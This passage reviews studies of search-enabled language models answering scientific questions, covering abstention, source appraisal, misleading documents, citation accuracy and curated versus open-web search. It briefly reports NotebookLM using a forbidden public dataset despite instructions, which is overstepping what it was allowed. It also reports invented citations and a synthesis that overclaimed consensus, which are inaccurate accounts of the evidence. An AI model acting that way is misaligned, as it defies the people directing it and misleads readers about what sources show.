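### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of question. If a question has an answer, search gives the model either the evidence or a reason to doubt itself, so abstention can rise or fall depending on how cautious the model was before. GPT-5.4 never declined to answer LitQA2 questions from memory, so search could make it more cautious there, while on the sequence tasks search could make it less cautious. If a question has no answer, search can only add material that looks like an answer, unless a page says that the answer is unknown.

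The instructions given to the models explain much more. The EMBL team told GPT-5.4 to rely on the search results, which gave it a clear reason to decline when those results were inadequate. Xie and colleagues gave models no such encouragement in their main comparison, and abstention improved when they added it.

The strength of the model matters too, but not in a simple way. Hermes3-3B lost most of its ability to abstain, while Llama-3.2-3B, about the same size, lost only 4 points. GPT-4o became more cautious with literature search and GPT-5.4 less so. The strongest models in the deleted-articles test seldom abstained. Very capable models can often answer correctly, so they may have learned to favor answering over abstaining.

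### Scientific questions that nobody can answer yet

A scientific question can be unanswerable because nobody has done the experiment, or because the studies conflict or are too weak to settle it. It can also have a false premise, such as an effect that later work failed to find, or leave out a condition that changes the answer, such as the species or the dose. For example, if nobody has repeated the hookworm-protein experiment on adult female mice, a model asked about adult females should say so. But a search would probably return the study of newborn males and make the model more likely to apply that result to adult females.

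Models have trouble with this kind of uncertainty even when they don't have to search. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about whether one treatment did better than another. Possible answers included "insufficient data" and "uncertain effect", which meant that the reviewers had analysed the data but couldn't reach a conclusion.

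The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4 percent of the questions. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to give a more definite answer. Prompting them to consider each study's design and grade its evidence didn't fix this. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tried to build abstention into the system instead of relying on the model's judgement. Their method has four steps:

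1. A language model breaks a scientific claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true and marks the critical ones.
2. A second, smaller model compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence and estimates how likely the sentence is to support or contradict it.
3. For each condition, the system subtracts the strongest contradiction score from the strongest support score. Its confidence in the verdict is the largest such difference, ignoring the sign, among the critical conditions.
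4. The system withholds its verdict if its confidence is below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage.

Withholding the least confident fifth of the answers cut the error rate from about 60 percent to about 50 percent on SciFact, a set of claims based on research papers. On PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions also based on research papers, it raised the error rate slightly with all six language models tested. With GPT-4o mini, for example, the rate rose from 51.5 to 56.0 percent. The confidence rule may be part of the problem, since one well-supported condition is enough for the system to assign high confidence even if it has no evidence for the others.

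When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the evidence check in their SciFact test, the system could only return "not enough information", and it scored 100 percent. This suggests that the evidence couldn't settle any of the claims, and that with the check on, the system wrongly declared about 60 percent of them supported or refuted.

*EMBL AI Librarian* comes closer to testing whether a system recognizes uncertainty when it uses a real search. The system has to search the literature on 419 claims about how proteins interact and decide whether the evidence supports each claim, refutes it or leaves it uncertain. The best version agreed with expert curators 80 percent of the time, but the paper doesn't report how often it was right about the uncertain claims.

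No study seems to have tested whether models decline to answer unanswerable scientific questions when they can search the open web. Forecasting is a related case, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search consistently improved AI agents' forecasts about the economy and sport, but often made no difference to forecasts about politics and about science and technology, or made them worse. The agents had to estimate how likely an event was, so the result doesn't show whether they would have declined to answer.

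In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested more directly how well models judge scientific uncertainty. They took 300 statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which rates its confidence in many of its findings from low to very high, removed the ratings, and asked models to supply them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7 percent right from memory and 89.3 percent with web search.

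This result may not show that search helps models recognise uncertainty, because the IPCC prints each rating directly after the statement and the model may simply have found it there. Finding the rating this way is search-time contamination if the aim is to test judgement. The result does suggest that search can help a model report uncertainty that experts have already written down, but few open questions have a published rating.

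## Whether models can judge and cite the sources they find

Critics of the open web worry that a model will give a clinic's sales page the same weight as a careful trial. The web's lack of curation is much less of a problem if the model can tell the two apart and accurately report what the trial found.

To answer a scientific question using web search, an agent has to find the right papers, judge how sound each one is, weigh the ones that disagree, and cite each for what it shows. Researchers have mostly tested these skills separately, and models are much better at some than at others.

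### Finding the right papers

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tools with eight researchers, who were graduate students or postdocs. Each had planned a project in their own field and chose up to 50 papers that mattered most for it. In mid-2025, other students who didn't know the projects gave a short description of each to ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which could search online. The eight researchers then marked which of the suggested papers were relevant to their project.

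| Tool | Papers suggested | Also on the researchers' lists | Relevant, but not on the lists | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 219 | 17 | 118 | 84 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 157 | 18 | 119 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 325 | 11 | 157 | 157 |

The researchers listed 194 papers in all, and the tools found between 6 and 9 percent of them. The published overlap of 2.2 to 5.4 percent is lower because it is a share of all the papers that either the researchers or the tool chose.

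The low overlap with the researchers' lists makes the tools look worse than they were. The researchers judged 87 percent of Deep Research's suggestions relevant, and each tool found more than 100 relevant papers that weren't on those lists. The matching rule also counted a paper as two different papers if a researcher filed it under "recent" and the tool filed it under "highly cited". No second expert searched for the same project, so it's unclear how much two experts would have agreed.

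The tools stayed close to the keywords in the project description, though, and missed foundational work and papers from neighbouring fields that the researchers had chosen. A newer model showed the same pattern. In July 2026, Hell and colleagues gave ChatGPT Pro 5.5 one of the projects, on whether a certain kind of field could have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe, and it found four of the 14 papers on the researcher's list, the same number as ChatGPT-4o.

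### Judging how sound a study is

Laurent and colleagues built the SourceQuality task in LABBench2 from 100 open-access systematic reviews in medicine, whose authors list the studies they excluded and explain why. For each of the 150 questions, the model gets the research question and one excluded study, is told that a panel of experts found the study unsuitable, and has to write the panel's reason itself. There is no checklist, because real studies often have flaws that no checklist anticipates.

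The scores come from Edison Scientific's *SourceQuality* leaderboard and are for runs in March 2026. In the second set of runs, the models could execute code and think longer.

| Model | Basic | With code and high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.7% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% | 62.0% |

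With 150 questions, each score has a sampling error of 2 to 4 points, so Gemini's lead is real, but most of the differences between the two columns could be due to chance. Code and extra thinking time lowered three of the five scores, so they don't seem to help much with this kind of judgement. In August 2026 the leaderboard had no results for newer models.

A score of 90 percent doesn't show that a model can spot a bad study, because the question already says that the study is unsuitable. An agent reading search results gets no such warning and might accept a study whose faults it could have explained if asked. The test also includes no sound studies, so it doesn't penalize a model that finds fault with everything. Some studies were excluded for relevance rather than quality, such as a trial in children left out of a review of adults. Because the reviews are public, the models may have seen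 some of the reasons for exclusion in training.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) avoids the first of these problems. A team led from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg chose 24 papers with conflicting evidence on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three experts and four models each read every paper and filled in a long questionnaire on its reliability, methods and strength as evidence. The team then added each model's answers to the experts' answers and checked whether agreement within the group fell.

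Adding GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano made no detectable difference. The two Gemini 2.5 models were more likely than the experts to decide that a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The models' most persistent weaknesses were in appraising methods and noticing contradictions within a paper, the skills an agent most needs if nobody has vetted its sources.

Matching the experts was also a modest standard. At least two of the three experts agreed on 92 percent of the multiple-choice answers, but a stricter measure of their agreement was only 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models also had the whole paper, which a search tool often doesn't supply.

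### Building the audit into the search

Instead of relying on a model's general judgement, developers can make it check every study it retrieves. Mohole, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRAG*, drew up 11 checks based on reporting standards such as PRISMA. They cover, for example, whether the numbers of participants are consistent, whether the paper explains missing data, whether the sample was large enough and whether an observational study adjusted for other possible causes. The system works like this:

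1. A language model marks each paper on every check that applies to it, with 1 for a pass, 0.5 for uncertain and 0 for a fail. The average is the paper's quality, q.
2. The system measures how closely the paper's text repeats evidence it already has. If the similarity is ρ, the paper contributes q × (1 − ρ), so ten copies of one press release count for little more than one.
3. It adds up the contributions of the papers that support the claim (S), those that refute it (R) and those that are neutral (N).
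4. It turns the totals into a score between 0 and 1.
5. It accepts the claim if the score passes a threshold, which is higher for bolder claims and rises as more papers become available.

The score in the fourth step comes from

log-odds = log((S + λ) / (R + λ)) − α × log(1 + N)

where λ stops a single paper from settling the matter and α sets the penalty for neutral papers. The team tuned both on a separate set of claims.

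Suppose two papers support a claim and a weaker one refutes it. Each supporting paper passes eight of ten applicable checks and has a similarity of 0.25 to earlier evidence, so it contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Together they bring S to 1.2, and the refuting paper contributes 0.3. With λ at 0.1 and no neutral papers, the odds are 1.3 to 0.4 and the score is about 0.76. The system would accept an ordinary claim, which has a threshold of 0.7, and reject a bold one, which has a threshold of 0.85.

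Mohole and colleagues tested VERIRAG on 100 biomedical claims, most of them from papers that journals later retracted. They compared it with four other ways of prompting a model to check claims against the same evidence, and repeated the test with four sets of papers, from the first findings to a later consensus. They measured macro F1, which averages how well a system identifies valid claims and how well it identifies invalid ones. VERIRAG scored between 0.53 and 0.65, which was 0.10 to 0.14 higher than the best of the other methods on each set.

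Those scores are less impressive than they look, because there were about 20 invalid claims for every valid one. A system that called every claim invalid would have scored about 0.49, matching or beating the best rival on three of the four sets. VERIRAG does distinguish some valid claims from invalid ones, since its verdicts had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.40 with the truth, compared with −0.13 to 0.18 for the rivals and 0 for a system that always gives the same answer. When the team removed the adjustable threshold, VERIRAG's macro F1 on one set fell from 0.59 to 0.22. Much of its advantage therefore depends on how strict the system is.

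The audit also covers only what a paper reports. VERIRAG correctly rejected a claim about the lungs of rats with high blood pressure because the paper had no power analysis (a calculation of how many animals the study needs) and no check for outliers, but many sound laboratory papers probably lack these too. VERIRAG wrongly accepted a claim about diseased arteries because it relied on the paper's description of a figure, which the figure did not support. A fraudulent paper with flawless reporting would probably pass the audit.

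### Weighing sources that disagree

An agent that finds conflicting sources can report the conflict, explain why it trusts one side, or ignore the problem. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls the third response "source blending", where the agent merges the sources into one conclusion without a caveat. It counts sources as conflicting only if they contradict each other on a central fact, give significantly different numbers, or reach opposite conclusions, not if one is just more detailed than another.

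*DRNOISE* (2026) shows how easily one bad source can mislead an agent. The researchers wrote 100 tasks whose answers the agent has to piece together from several records. In one task, the agent has to identify the supplier that held a safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. No single document names the supplier, but two separate chains of records lead to it. The researchers ran each task twice, and the second time they added one ordinary-looking document that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a short trade review naming the wrong supplier.

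| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Gave the false answer on tasks it had got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The true records were still available, and the agents had shown that they could use them. But they often stopped searching once they found a direct answer, and sometimes kept the false answer even after retrieving records that disproved it. Prompting them to verify what they found helped only partly. GPT-5.4 lost 48 points instead of 66 in a different agent framework, so the size of the loss depends on the software around a model as well as the model itself.

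A simple calculation shows why stopping early does so much damage. Suppose an agent needs m more steps to reach the evidence against a false answer, and at each step there is a probability s that it stops and accepts the answer. Even if it always answers correctly once it has that evidence, it will be wrong with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m

If s is 20 percent and m is five, the agent accepts the false answer 67 percent of the time. Allowing it more searches doesn't help, because it stops before using all the searches it already has.

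These tasks use invented business records, so the numbers don't apply directly to science. For a question like the one about the hookworm protein, a paper states the answer, and a false web page would have to outweigh that paper to mislead a model. The tasks are more like asking whether a treatment works, because that answer depends on many trials, while a confident summary of it may be easy to find. The models compared with Cochrane reviewers struggled with such evidence even when given the trials directly.

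### Citing a paper for what it shows

A citation can fail because the paper doesn't exist, the citation gets its details wrong, or the paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Citations to nonexistent papers used to be very common. *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles* found that 159 of the 162 articles cited by GPT-3.5 were fake, as were 53 of the 257 cited by GPT-4.

By mid-2025 invented papers were rare but wrong details were not. Hell and colleagues checked 641 references that the tools had suggested and the researchers hadn't listed:

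| Tool | References | All details right | Real paper, wrong details | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 139 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 196 | 23% | 76% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 306 | 19% | 75% | 7% |

The most common citation error was a wrong first author. Deep Research did far better than ChatGPT-4o, probably because it looked papers up more thoroughly before listing them. Sun and Peng likewise found that Claude's citations for magnetic materials were much more reliable when it searched than when it relied on memory.

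It is harder to establish whether a cited paper supports the claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) checked the sources language models cited for medical questions and found that 50 to 90 percent of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by those sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported. The two figures are compatible, since if 30 percent of statements are unsupported, independently of one another, only about 17 percent of five-statement answers will be fully supported (0.7⁵).

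Newer models still make this mistake. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tests agents on open biomedical research questions, and the researchers had language models judge whether each real paper an agent cited supported the claim:

| Model | Real papers cited | Support the claim | Partly support it | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
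| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |

The judges read only titles and abstracts and would have missed support in the main text, so the true figures are probably better. Wrong citations were about as common in well-grounded answers as in others, so a reader can't infer from a well-grounded answer that its citations are right.

Automated judging is itself unreliable, so any study that uses a model as the judge has a sizeable margin of error. *Med-V1* (2026) asked models whether a cited article supports a claim and compared their verdicts with expert assessments. GPT-5 scored 0.703, and the two small models trained for the task scored 0.748 and 0.733.

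Developers can make citations easier to check by requiring an exact quotation for each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on 222 clinical questions. Each model received the relevant sections of American heart and diabetes guidelines and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked that the quotation was in the source, and a language model judged whether it supported the whole claim. The team then searched the same sections for better quotations to see how many of the remaining claims the guidelines did support. Results for seven of the models:

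| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | After searching for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

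Opus 5's quotations supported at least part of nearly every claim but were often too short, so its 37.1 percent doesn't mean that it made up the rest. For example, a model might write that adults aged 40 to 75 with diabetes should take a statin but quote only the words recommending the statin. A reader would then have to open the guideline to confirm the age range.

The last column is most comparable to Wu's figure because it counts a claim as supported if the support is anywhere in the sections the model read. By that measure, roughly 7 to 15 percent of the stronger models' claims were unsupported, compared with 30 percent of GPT-4o's statements in Wu's study. Some of the difference comes from the task, which was easier because Zhang and colleagues gave the models a few good documents, while GPT-4o had to find its own on the web.

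### A literature review from start to finish

Al Kalbani and colleagues tested most of these skills together on a single literature. One of them had published a 2025 review of all 102 peer-reviewed articles that use the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Eighteen of the articles discuss the plume in substance and 84 mention it in passing. Because the team knew the full set, it could count the articles each tool missed.

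The researchers ran six tools in July and August 2026, all on entry-level paid plans. Three were the research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Two were coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which can control a browser on the user's computer. The sixth was NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads.

The team asked the tools to find every article containing the phrase. They dropped NotebookLM's search from the results because it had used the review's own public dataset despite being told not to, a clear case of search-time contamination. The two coding agents also repeated the search after logging in to a university library.

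| Tool | Articles found (of 102) | After library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web interface) | 7 | not tested |

Together, the five tools found 57 articles without a login. Gemini reported 35 but named only 16, so it may have found more than 16. Logging in made more difference than the choice of agent. It gave the agents access to subscription journals and to websites that had blocked them, and the test can't separate the two effects. Without a login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles from the American Meteorological Society, most of which are free to read, because the society's site blocked its requests. The tools found 78 percent of the articles published since 2020 but only 48 percent of those from 1995 to 2019.

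Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM then received all 102 articles and filled in a database with one row per article. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but partly because they classed so many as substantial. Codex put 84 of the 102 in that group. The tools were much better at copying text than at judging how much information an article contained about the plume.

The same three tools wrote a critical synthesis on ten themes. Two experts rated each theme from 1 to 5 on several criteria, without knowing which tool had written which synthesis. Reviewer A was the original review's lead author, and reviewer B was an independent storm researcher.

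| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing mentions classed as substantial (of 84) | 66 | 65 | 34 |
| Database quotations copied exactly | 100 of 100 | 94 of 101 | 101 of 101 |
| Articles cited in the synthesis | 27 | 41 | 79 |
| Rating for accuracy, reviewers A and B | 3.7, 3.8 | 4.2, 3.7 | 4.3, 3.6 |
| Rating for insight, reviewers A and B | 3.2, 2.4 | 3.4, 2.3 | 4.2, 2.5 |

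Both reviewers rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight, but they disagreed about which tool was best, and their ratings matched exactly only 24 percent of the time. The tools were weakest at describing where the literature agrees. They had been instructed to describe something as a consensus only if the articles demonstrated it, yet one synthesis described an "absolute consensus", and reviewer A found all three syntheses overconfident on this theme. NotebookLM's synthesis contained only two direct quotations, and both had errors. It attributed one to a published article, but the words came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

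When proposing new research, NotebookLM listed four gaps that the articles had already named. Codex and Claude Code also worked out gaps themselves, such as the lack of a systematic study of where the plume's air comes from. Several of these gaps were close to the original review's recommendations. All three tools went beyond the plume to broader topics.

The test covers one topic, with one run per tool and task, so some of the differences between tools may be chance. The synthesis instructions penalised unsupported statements without asking for interpretation, which probably lowered the ratings for insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the tools can help with a review but can't yet write one alone.

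### Newer models, and what a reader can check in two minutes

The clearest improvement is in the accuracy of references. When Hell and colleagues tried ChatGPT Pro 5.5 on one project, all 40 new papers it suggested existed and had the right title, first author, year and journal. ChatGPT-4o had got a detail wrong in three out of four references. The team expects that better use of search tools explains much of the improvement. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented articles in the five searches they scored or in the syntheses, though two search reports gave real articles the wrong titles. More thinking time may also help, since *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more verifiable references at higher effort settings.

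It is less clear whether models are getting better at supporting their claims. GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, quoted slightly better evidence than GPT-5.4 and far better evidence than Claude Opus 5. DRNoise's results also suggest that a model can do well on research tasks and still accept a false summary.

Models are unreliable at checking references. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a test in which 13 models with online search classified 100 references, half valid and half invalid. They averaged 38 percent correct, below the 50 percent they would have scored by calling every reference valid.

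A reader can do better by hand in about two minutes per claim. The first step is to open the link and compare the title and first author with the citation, since tools most often got those details wrong. The reader can then search the page for the key term or number instead of trusting a page reference, because NotebookLM gave the right page for fewer than half of its exact quotations. Comparing the surrounding sentences with the claim would catch, for example, a summary that had swapped the two VGlut2 results in the hookworm-protein question. The top of the page usually shows whether the source is a journal article, a news story or a clinic's website, and often whether the journal has retracted the paper.

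To check citations faster, a reader can ask the tool for a table with one claim, one exact quotation and one source per row. Al Kalbani and colleagues could check the quotations in their databases with a short program, but had to search through the syntheses by hand.

Even a careful check of this kind misses some errors. One of the plume syntheses described the plume as a layer of warm, moist air, as several of the articles do. But the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism places warm, dry air above a moist layer, and it took an expert to notice the difference.

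## Whether curated literature search does better than the open web

Models often fail to notice that a source is weak, so one remedy is to keep weak sources out of the search. Several teams have compared a model that searches the open web with one that searches scholarly papers, specialist databases or a short list of trusted sites. Curated search usually does better, but most of its leads are small, and the choice of questions favours one side in nearly every test. *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (2026), which tests agents that check biomedical claims in PubMed, calls the evidence for choosing among designs for such agents "thin".

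### Changing only the search

The most informative comparisons keep the model the same and change only what it can search. In the EMBL experiment, GPT-5.4 answered LitQA2 questions with web search and then with Librarian, the team's literature search. *EMBL AI Librarian* reports percentages, and the counts below follow from them:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
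| Web search | 64 | 20 | 7 | 92.3% | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| Literature search | 71 | 15 | 4 | 95.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |

The percentages for literature search fit a total of 90 questions, so one of the 91 probably dropped out of that run. The lead of 8.6 points amounts to about eight questions. A rough 95 percent margin for a gap between two scores of this size is

1.96 × √(0.703 × 0.297 / 91 + 0.789 × 0.211 / 91) ≈ 0.13

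or about 13 points either way. The true gap could therefore be anything from 4 points in favour of web search to 21 points in favour of literature search.

That calculation treats the two runs as if they had used different questions. Because they used the same ones, a paired test, which counts only the questions answered correctly with one search and incorrectly with the other, could be more sensitive. But with a net gain of eight, the result would pass the usual 5 percent threshold only if no more than two questions were answered correctly with web search and incorrectly with literature search. The published totals don't show how many such questions there were.

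Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler form of curation in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*. They used 130 questions written from the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology, half of them factual and half about how to treat a described patient. In March 2025, three Perplexity models answered every question four times while searching the whole web and four times while searching only the websites of the academy and its journals. Two neurologists marked each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system produced it, and a third settled their disagreements.

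| Model | Correct, whole web | Correct, two neurology sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

The restriction helped the weakest model, Sonar, most. About one in eight of Sonar's answers were wrong when it searched the whole web, and the restriction cut that share by a third. The two stronger models gave about as many wrong answers as before, so their gain came from improving answers that had been incomplete or slightly off.

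The team also tested OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals that searches only its own index of biomedical literature. It got 82.5 percent right, barely more than the two stronger Perplexity models, which searched the whole web. OpenEvidence doesn't publish its technical details, so its underlying model may have been better or worse than Perplexity's.

The third comparison comes from *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 621 tasks that require combining several pieces of information. Only one of its six subjects, medicine and biology, is scientific. One task in that subject is to identify a clinical trial from clues about the bacterium it tested on skin and the location of a study site in Chicago. GPT-5 and the open-weight GLM-4.5 tried the 83 medical and biological tasks with web search, then with 15 biomedical tools and no web search. A language model compared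 their answers with the reference answers.

| | Web search | Specialist tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medicine and biology | 53.1% | 43.4% |
| GLM-4.5, medicine and biology | 27.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5, all six subjects | 38.2% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.5, all six subjects | 20.6% | 21.5% |

With the tools, one model got six more questions right and the other got eight fewer, but either change could be due to chance. Du and colleagues found that models often called a tool incorrectly or picked the wrong one, and that calling errors were more common when the tools had more settings. The 15 biomedical tools have 68 settings between them, while a web search needs little more than a query. A model that can't operate a specialist source may give worse answers with it than with the web, even if the source has better information.

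### How the choice of questions affects the result

The EMBL team kept only the LitQA2 questions whose source paper Librarian could fetch in full from Europe PMC, the collection it searches. They did this to test how well the search works rather than how much the collection contains. But a scientist doesn't know in advance whether the collection has the right paper.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let c be the share of questions whose paper is in the collection, g the lead of literature search on those questions, and d the lead of web search on all the others. Literature search does better overall only if

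c × g > (1 − c) × d

For LitQA2, c is 91 out of 199, or 46 percent, and g is 8.6 points. Literature search loses its overall lead if web search does more than about 7 points better on the other 108 questions, a difference of only about eight questions. Librarian would probably get few of those 108 right, because it would usually have just the abstract, and LitQA2's questions are designed to require more than that. Web search could find some of the papers on authors' own pages or publishers' sites. If web search's lead on those questions, d, were 30 points, a collection would have to hold the papers for about 78 percent of all the questions for literature search to do better overall.

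Librarian had a second, smaller advantage. The team gave it a hint about LitQA2, describing the short, exact answers the questions require and instructing it to keep every named protein, organism and method in its queries. The paper mentions no equivalent hint for web search.

The neurology study has a more obvious problem, because the two permitted sites belong to the organisation that wrote the answer key. Restricting the search to them shows the model where to find the expected answers. In ordinary use, a doctor may not know which organisation has the best answer. A model that relied on a newer trial or a European guideline could give a defensible answer and still lose marks for disagreeing with the American guideline.

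Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the result, because they had paraphrased some of the questions, the patient cases required applying several recommendations at once, and no model came close to full marks. They also argue that OpenEvidence did about as well without being restricted to the academy's sites, which would suggest that using reliable sources matters more than using these particular ones. But OpenEvidence's 82.5 percent is closer to the 80 and 81 percent that the two stronger models scored when searching the whole web than to the 88 and 89 percent they scored when restricted to the two sites. That is consistent instead with much of the gain coming from pointing the models to the source of the answer key.

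The test is fair for a US neurologist who wants to know what the academy recommends, and it shows that a search limited to two sites can find those recommendations. It is much weaker evidence about curation in general. The team suggests a better test that would keep the American questions but restrict the search to European neurology guidelines.

InfoMosaic-Bench, by contrast, should strongly favor specialist tools, because Du and colleagues built its tasks from the tools' own output and rewrote each one until a model with only web search failed to solve it. Yet GPT-5 solved more than half of the medical and biological tasks with web search and fewer with the tools. Both models are from 2025, and BioMedArena's richer set of biomedical tools raised scores a great deal, so better tools and newer models might do much better.

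### A field where the experts disagree

Most of these questions have a single agreed answer. Curation could matter more where the literature conflicts, because a model then has to weigh papers instead of finding the right one. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues tested this on cuprates, a family of high-temperature superconductors, in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026). Physicists have argued since the 1980s about why these copper compounds conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures as high as about −140 °C, far above the range of ordinary superconductors.

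Twelve specialists recommended 15 review articles and wrote 67 questions, some of which asked what evidence supports a particular theory. The team gathered the papers that the reviews cite, added 28 recent ones, and used a language model to pick out the 1,726 that report experiments. NotebookLM and a system that the team built on Gemini 1.5 Flash answered the questions from those papers. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini answered the same questions with access to the web.

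Nine specialists graded the answers from December 2024 without being told which system had written them. They gave 0, 1 or 2 points for balance between viewpoints, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence. The team then tested whether the differences between systems were larger than chance would explain:

| | Balance | Completeness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM against the four web systems | Better than all four | Better than all four | Better than all four |
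| The team's own system against the four web systems | Better than Perplexity and Claude, level with ChatGPT and Gemini | Level with all four | Better than Claude, probably worse than the other three |

The last cell is an inference, because the published significance tests give the size of each difference but not its direction. NotebookLM scored much higher than the team's own system on evidence but only slightly higher than ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, so the team's system must have scored below those three.

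Guo and colleagues conclude that curated sources beat the web, but of their two curated systems, only NotebookLM did so consistently. The other had the same 1,726 papers and did no better than the web systems on completeness. The team attributes this to that system's simple method of finding passages, which suggests that a curated collection helps little unless the system searches it well.

NotebookLM had advantages besides its sources. The team had instructed it to summarise the major points of view, prefer experimental results to theories and write for a reader with a PhD in physics, and the graders were looking for much the same things. The web systems received only the question and a request for experimental references, links and a concise answer. The blinding may also have been incomplete, since one of NotebookLM's published answers opens with a statement that it summarises the provided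 sources. NotebookLM is a Google product, and Google researchers took part in the study.

The systems also differed in their access to the papers. Venugopalan and Kim (2026) report in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* that the web systems could read 765 of the experimental papers for free. The other 961, more than half of the collection, came from publishers. Some of NotebookLM's lead may therefore come from having the full text of paywalled papers, which a web search with a library login could also read.

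The specialists' comments support critics of the open web more than the scores do. The specialists complained that the web systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints, and sometimes repeated a theorist's speculation about an experiment without a caveat. Perplexity illustrated some answers with sketches and artists' impressions from presentations. But all six systems did well on questions whose answer was a definite number, so the choice of sources mattered most where the field is unsettled.

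### How much depends on the model and the search method

Literature tools also do well in a much larger comparison, though the agents compared use different models. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 research problems. The team, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI, gave many of the agents the same tools for searching a large collection of papers, and also tested commercial products that use their own search. The two most relevant tests are a set of 75 multiple-choice questions from LitQA2 and a set of 100 computer science questions that need long answers, graded by language models.

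| System | Searches | LitQA2 | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in a basic agent | Papers | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o in the same agent | Papers | 22.7% | 53.3% |
| Asta Scholar QA with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Papers | not tested | 87.7% |
| Elicit | Papers | not tested | 85.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Web | not tested | 79.4% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Web | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| You.com Research API | Web | 8.0% | 55.0% |

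The literature tools lead on both tests, but on LitQA2 the margin of error on each of the higher scores is 9 or 10 points, so the gap between GPT-5 and Perplexity could be chance. On the computer science questions, GPT-5 with literature tools and OpenAI's web-based agent scored about the same. Asta Scholar QA and Elicit scored higher mainly because they gave better citations, which help scientists check the answers.

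The comparison favours the literature tools in the same way as the EMBL experiment. Bragg and colleagues kept only questions that their own collection could answer, which left 85 from LitQA2, including ten for development. They also built the Asta systems that did best. The web products had one possible advantage, because they could have found leaked copies of the questions, while the shared collection excluded everything published after the test was created.

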